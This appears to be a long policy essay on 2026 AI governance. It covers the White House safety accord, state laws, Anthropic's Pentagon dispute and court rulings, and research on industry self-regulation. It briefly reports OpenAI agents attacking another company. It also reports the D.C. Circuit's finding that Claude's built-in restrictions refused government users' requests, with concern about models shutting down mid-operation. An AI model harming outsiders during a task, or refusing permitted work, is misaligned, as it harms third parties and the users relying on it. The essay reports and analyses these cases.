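The accord sets a stricter standard for outside audits than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties. Congress gave the SEC power to censure the brokers' self-regulatory bodies, but no agency has that power over the accord's signatories. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign it, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

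The White House later set deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will hire their own auditors, as Enron did, so the value of the audits will depend largely on whether those standards require auditors to be independent and to publish their findings.

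State law could indirectly give the accord some legal force. SB 53 requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish such practices. If a company commits to annual outside audits in its California framework, the Attorney General can penalise it for skipping one, so a careful company may leave that commitment out.

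### The failed talks in Congress

Senators had been discussing much stronger legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In mid-September, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. On the morning of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

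Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a separate AI safety bill that week, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). When a sponsor asks the Senate to pass a bill without a vote, one senator's objection can stop it, so the episode doesn't show how many senators would have supported the bill.

The accord may have made legislation less urgent, much as the film and game ratings did. Its text mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories therefore disagreed with the White House from the first day about whether the accord was a step towards a law or a substitute for one.

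### Amodei's proposal and the case for staying voluntary

In November Amodei proposed a law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

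This would reverse the arrangement in SB 53, since public officials would decide whether a company could proceed. It would also address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, because American competitors would have to wait too.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The objection has some merit. If every American developer had to wait 90 days at the same stage, the leader would keep its lead over the others. Large companies can also spread the cost of audits and inspectors over more revenue, as the biggest DNA suppliers can with screening. And officials would have to rely on the companies that build the newest models for much of what they know about them.

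But the charge does not fit some parts of the proposal well. The power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A foreign developer that the law did not cover could use the 90 days to catch up, which would hurt the American leader most. Congress could also exempt small companies, as California did. A company's commercial interest in a rule is a good reason to examine the details, but it does not show that the rule is unnecessary.

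A better argument for keeping the frameworks voluntary is that legislators may write the wrong rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders find them hard to examine. Companies can also adopt voluntary rules quickly. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while New York's legislation will take effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it.

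Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, answered that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI had a published framework, a legal duty to follow it and good commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, yet it took days to notice that its agents were attacking another company. Voluntary audits might have found the weakness earlier, but a company under pressure to release its next model can postpone them.

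AI changes quickly, which is also a reason to let an agency update the rules. New York has moved toward this by giving its new office the power to make rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### Whether federal law should override the states

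Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order against state regulation, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court and agencies to look for conflicts with existing federal law, as the FTC has done with Colorado's AI Act.

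Developers reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. A company may have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours but have 15 days to report it to California, if it counts as an incident there at all. To reduce the problem, both states let officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, though California requires the federal rule to be at least as strict. California's SB 53 also blocks cities and counties from adopting new rules on catastrophic AI risks.

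Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The merits of pre-emption depend largely on what would replace the state laws. The Senate's draft would have replaced them with a duty of care and a federal power to block dangerous models. If Congress overrode the state laws and left only the accord, developers could stop following their frameworks without breaking any American law written for them.

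SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. California can therefore do little to hold a developer to its safety framework if the developer's contract with a federal agency, such as the Pentagon, requires something else.

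## Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that every contract for AI services must let it use the product for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon on terms that ruled out two uses, and it refused to drop those terms. The government then labelled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the label was legal, and a Senate committee has proposed its own rules on the same subjects.

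### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

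Military customers used a version called Claude Gov, on looser terms than the public got. They could use it for tasks such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But nobody could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the software itself would pick a target and launch the strike. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these two limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

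In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

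On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the request into a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Officials feared that the company might try to block uses it disliked, although Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

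Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might take Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

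The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and within days the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power.

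Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who never raised such concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days earlier. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, also accepting "all lawful purposes". The contract wording OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Amodei is a competitor, but the Pentagon can loosen a limit that depends on its own policy by changing that policy.

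### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that a supplier should not be able to use its terms of service to forbid something that Congress permits and the commander-in-chief orders. It reasons that voters choose the president and Congress, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

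The argument also has a practical version, that an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to pick up the phone. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, stressed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* the uncertainty that arises "when a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses".

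The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either thing that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It defended the surveillance limit by arguing that the law has gaps. Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". Government agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. That used to matter less, because no agency had enough analysts to read millions of records. An AI model could combine those records into profiles of almost everyone,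 and each step might be lawful.

Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but justified the weapons limit by saying that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. The limit is therefore closer to a crane maker's load limit than to a political veto. The company that trains a model has seen many failures that its customer may discover only in combat.

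Parnell's assurance does not settle the matter, because the Pentagon's standard for human involvement allows weapons that choose their own targets. Its Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with such weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can do this by deciding when, where and how to deploy the weapon.

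The democratic argument is also weaker than it appears. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, and Hegseth can rewrite the directive if he notifies the defence committees within 30 days. So for autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" largely meant whatever the Pentagon allowed itself, within the law of war.

But Anthropic's limits were even less accountable to the public. A private company wrote and negotiated them by email, and it could have given them up in those negotiations without telling anyone. They also covered only Claude, so the Pentagon could buy other companies' models, just as the police could still buy face recognition from others after three companies stopped selling it to them. State law could not help either, since California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity. Only Congress could turn the two limits into rules that bound the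 Pentagon whichever model it bought.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the two statutes can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other designation, along with the wider bans, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

The statute before Lin dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through a globalised supply chain. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary, that the government should have let Anthropic respond first, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism.

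The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on military systems. To change anything, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

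Government lawyers replied that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That is a real problem, but it applies to every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was distrust. Michael's memo had attributed this partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", wording that helped turn a procurement dispute into a free-speech case.

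Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude only days before he called the company a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

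Lin wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. She rejected the penalties that went beyond ending the contract. Her order also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

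### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has broader wording. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law by two votes to one.

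Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the statute does not require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls how the model operates and denies its user a function. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

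Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented only on this point. She applied the same rules of interpretation, also considered the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was aiming at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had written its limits into a contract that the Pentagon could read. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

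The two courts also read the facts differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In California, the incident the government repeatedly cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence.

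That addresses the suspicion of sabotage better than it addresses Katsas's worry about reliability. He wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Training can make a model refuse an order, even though a contract clause cannot, and Claude Gov has some of the public model's protections. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it deploys a model, but no set of tests covers every situation that could arise in a war.

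On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. That finding is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint about the press. The majority also found no due process violation, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given it a fair chance to contest them. The statute normally requires notice before an exclusion but lets the government delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

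In April, the judges had already refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

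Together, the two rulings leave Anthropic roughly where interim orders had put it in the spring. MeriTalk reported then that the company was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that military contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, fears that the government can now use a security law to dictate contract terms. Suppose a company licenses mapping software to the army for planning routes but not for choosing targets. If the software enforces that restriction, the company could meet the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk. As a safeguard, the statute requires the head of the agency to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This requirement offers companies little protection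 if judges defer to whatever the agency writes. Lin noted that nothing in the government's evidence showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. His forecast rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

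### What the Senate committee kept

Several Democrats tried to put limits like Anthropic's into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had a separate bill. The text that advanced came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who introduced it on 8 June 2026. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which largely followed their wording. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, along with large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

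| | Anthropic's terms | Directive 3000.09 | Slotkin's bill | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Forbidden for Claude | Allowed after a review, with "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No killing without human authorisation | Allowed after a review, with human judgment, supervision and a way to intervene |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden for Claude | Not covered | Forbidden | Less specific protection than in the rival Democratic bills |
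| AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | No separate rule | No specific ban | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Who can change the rule | Anthropic, in its contracts | The Pentagon, which must notify Congress | Congress | Congress |

A drone might fly over a battlefield, identify tanks and attack them without human approval. Anthropic's terms would not let Claude make those choices. Under the directive, the Pentagon could use the drone if it had passed the required review and a commander had judged it right to send the drone. Slotkin's bill would require a person to authorise the killing. The committee's text would allow the attack if operators could supervise and stop the drone and the system recorded how it selected each target.

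The committee therefore made the Pentagon's existing standard, which had never been clearly defined, more precise instead of adopting Anthropic's limit on weapons. The duty to provide a way to intervene could be a significant addition. The directive distinguishes fully autonomous weapons from those that an operator can monitor and halt, and the committee's wording seems to push the first kind towards the second. Yet in the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

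The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have far fewer people to handle a much larger workload.

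The firmest rule in the text bans letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This rule did not come from Anthropic, as members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, so a president could still decide to launch while relying on a target list that an AI model had drawn up.

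The text falls furthest short of Anthropic's terms on surveillance, where the company also had its strongest case for new law. Better engineering may one day make autonomous weapons reliable enough to meet Amodei's objection, but it would not close a gap in privacy law, and a more capable model would make that gap more dangerous.

The committee's text would mainly make the Pentagon's own directive permanent, and most of its wording does not come from Anthropic's private restriction. In April, the Congressional Research Service had already suggested that Congress could write the directive into statute if it wanted more oversight. The dispute probably helped put the subject on the agenda within four months.

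Even that was not yet law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. The two chambers must agree on a single text, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one of them wants. If they drop these provisions, the directive, which the defence secretary can rewrite, will remain the main American rule on autonomous weapons.

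## Research on whether private rules hasten or delay legislation

Anthropic's contract terms probably helped put military AI on Congress's agenda, but the White House accord may have made a general AI law seem less urgent. Episodes like these can't show which effect is more common, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without them. Economists and political scientists have studied the question using models, experiments and pollution records, mostly in the context of environmental rules.

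Private rules may hasten legislation by showing lawmakers that a precaution is practical, and by giving companies that already pay for it a reason to want their competitors to pay too. DNA suppliers that screen orders, for example, want this of their competitors. Private rules may instead delay legislation by solving enough of the problem that voters and campaigners lose interest in a law. Innes and Sam (2008) list both effects among the possible motives for cutting pollution voluntarily. A company may hope to discourage environmental groups from lobbying, or to bring on tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs.

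### Doing just enough to prevent a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled how voluntary action can forestall a law. In their model, citizens organise and lobby for a law only if they expect to gain more from it than they spend on the campaign. An industry can prevent the campaign by acting first and restraining itself just enough that the law would no longer be worth the expense to them.

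Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and have a 50% chance of success. The expected gain is 50, so citizens come out 20 ahead by campaigning. Now suppose the industry voluntarily provides benefits worth 40. The law would add only 60, and the expected gain from campaigning falls to:

0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30

That only covers the cost of the campaign, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. More generally, if the law is worth *B* and the campaign costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the industry has to provide *B* − *c*/*p*. The table shows this amount when the law is worth 100.

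| Chance of success | Cost of the campaign | Voluntary action needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 40 |
| 80% | 30 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 |

An industry that faces well-organised opponents must therefore do a lot, while one whose opponents can barely afford to campaign need do nothing.

Citizens can still benefit from this. In the first example, they expected a net gain of 20 from campaigning, and they get 40 without spending anything. The industry also gains if its voluntary measures cost less than it expected to lose by fighting the campaign and perhaps having to obey the law. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which both sides are better off, counting the money they save on politics. But citizens would still have preferred the law, which was worth 100 to them.

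The calculation also assumes that the voluntary measures will last. If citizens think there is an even chance that the industry will drop them once campaigning stops, the measures are worth only 20. The expected gain from a campaign is then 40, which makes campaigning worthwhile again. Citizens who trust the industry too much can end up with neither the law nor the measures. That was the outcome for drone geofencing when DJI removed its airport blocks.

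However, if companies that want to bind their rivals contribute 20 towards the campaign, citizens have to contribute only 10, and the campaign is worthwhile even after the industry has provided its 40. The same private restriction can therefore weaken the public's demand for a law while giving the companies that follow it a reason to want one.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later model that follows companies, activists and regulators over time and includes boycotts. It finds that self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delays. When no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts companies. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to forestall its rules, which hurts activists.

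When companies make a promise and no law follows, the promise may also not be the reason. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest help to companies that meet environmental goals. In the model, governments can turn to these weak agreements when political opposition has already made a stronger measure impossible, whereas earlier work had treated them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. The White House accord could be an example, since Trump opposed regulating AI before the companies signed it and the accord therefore may not have delayed any law.

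### Experiments on the demand for regulation

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their model on American data about toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut toxic releases when that threat grew. This supports the claim that political pressure leads companies to restrain themselves, but it doesn't show that their restraint then prevents laws.

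*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The bird conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they might be expected to see through a token gesture.

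The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. Holdouts may therefore help sustain demand for a law, so an industry that wants to avoid one has a reason to persuade them to join.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, however, reports two experiments in which public support for legislation could increase when companies announced changes to their practices, although the effect depended on people's political views. One explanation is that the announcement prompts people to think the issue needs regulating.

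The two sets of results may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than companies' voluntary practices, while the other experiments concerned laws that would make companies' own practices compulsory. A private rule could plausibly make it easier to pass a law that copies it but harder to pass one that goes further. California's AI bills fit this pattern. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required more than the companies' existing frameworks, and then signed SB 53, which built on them. But two decisions by one governor are weak evidence, and he had other reasons to prefer the narrower bill.

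Experiments like these are also limited because they record what people say soon after learning about a company's policy. Legislators have months to reconsider, during which they hear from lobbyists and constituents.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a test outside the laboratory. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The most damaging event was the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that the codes appeared in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

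In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no level of performance. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could decide by how much, and using less paper in the office might count. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and ten years on the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

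If the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was meant to prevent legislation on chemical accidents, it failed. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make companies list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen and carry out a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that Responsible Care has much in common with these requirements. The industry was drafting its programme at about the same time as Congress was debating the amendments, so Congress may have borrowed from the industry, or the industry may have seen the law coming. The similarity may also be because both were responding to Bhopal.

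### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether companies in the Responsible Care programme improved faster than those outside it. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

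The emissions figures came from reports that federal law requires factories to file. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

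Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but that total is a poor measure of the programme's success, because progress sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members, while members improved no faster than before.

This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because members might have differed from other companies in ways the data missed, such as reporting their emissions more carefully. To allow for this, King and Lenox also compared each company or facility with its own record. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, with this method, the programme's effect could be estimated only from companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and there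 were few of those. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm and more confident that it had not sped up its members' progress. They also noted that it might have improved things they did not measure, such as worker safety.

They argue that membership gave companies a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little else, because outsiders could no longer easily tell it from a careful one. Barnett and King later noted the same pattern in several well-studied programmes. Researchers had found that these programmes benefited companies, but had not found that they limited the harm their members did.

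That is a problem for the more hopeful reading of Maxwell's model, in which citizens gain by accepting voluntary action instead of campaigning. Suppose citizens believe the industry provides benefits worth 40 when they are really worth 10. They call off the campaign and get 10, when they could have expected 20 from campaigning. Voluntary action can then prevent a law while achieving little of what the law would have achieved.

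### When companies keep their promises

American nuclear power had a better record of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run the plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's safety. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful. It could rely on the federal agency that licenses the plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance.

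In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of breaking the rules.

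Maxwell and colleagues found that the threat of regulation made companies cut pollution, but Short and Toffel's results suggest that a promise made to escape a specific penalty is less reliable than one a company makes for its own reasons. Regular inspection avoids this problem because it continues after a company makes its promise. American AI developers mostly face no such inspection.

### Early evidence on AI

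Experiments on AI have so far shown more about which rules people want than about how company promises affect their views. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries with a conjoint experiment, in which people judged packages of rules that differed in several features at once. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. The experiment didn't test whether a pledge such as the White House accord would change anyone's mind. But people who trusted technology companies were not significantly less likely to support regulation, which suggests that companies may need more than trust to end demand for a law.

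In Europe, waiting for private rules has delayed part of a law that had already passed. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and relies on standards bodies to work out the technical details. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that those standards were late and that this was a key reason for postponing the duties. A city that adopts the National Electrical Code doesn't risk this delay, because the private text already exists when the city makes it law.

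### What the histories can teach about AI

*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) concludes from the history of older technologies that AI needs flexible regulation, developed in steps with the industry's help. It treats Asilomar as a successful act of scientific self-regulation, with containment rules that laboratories around the world later adopted, and credits light early rules with helping the internet grow.

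Conclusions about private rules depend heavily on the choice of examples. People remember Asilomar fondly partly because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe. Responsible Care also had flexible rules and the chemical industry's full participation, but it doesn't seem to have made its members cut pollution any faster. Industry growth is also a questionable measure of success, since an industry can grow quickly while its safety rules achieve very little.

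Even a fair selection would leave few cases to learn from. King and Lenox had data on thousands of facilities but warned that they had studied only one programme. Nuclear power adds a second case, but that industry had fewer companies, less competition and a powerful regulator. Nobody can tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. It is therefore hard to predict what will happen in AI, which resembles nuclear power in having only a handful of leading companies, but where those companies compete fiercely and no federal regulator licenses their models.

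Having so few companies could lead to better private rules, because a small group can agree more easily and each member has more to lose if another's mistake discredits them all. But Malhotra's experiments suggest that a rule the whole industry accepts also does the most to weaken demand for a stricter law, so having few companies could make legislation less likely.

The speed of AI development weakens the comparison further. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on medicine, where independent reviewers monitor clinical trials, and aviation, where airlines and authorities have to report safety incidents and share what they learn. It treats both as useful but imperfect models. AI abilities change so quickly that a test done before release may soon be out of date, and experts disagree more about what to measure than about whether a patient has recovered or an aircraft is fit to fly. These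 are stronger objections to copying a particular test than to copying the institutions. An independent reviewer can switch to a new test, and a duty to report accidents is still useful when the technology changes.

Finding independent reviewers is a harder problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private bodies to oversee the leading developers, but says that at least some of their experts would probably come from those companies and might still own shares in them. Its possible remedies include making staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. Congress set a similar cap for the board that oversees auditors. But auditing had existed for generations, and plenty of people who understood it no longer worked for an audit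 firm. Far fewer people know how to test the newest AI models, and many of them work for the companies that make the models.
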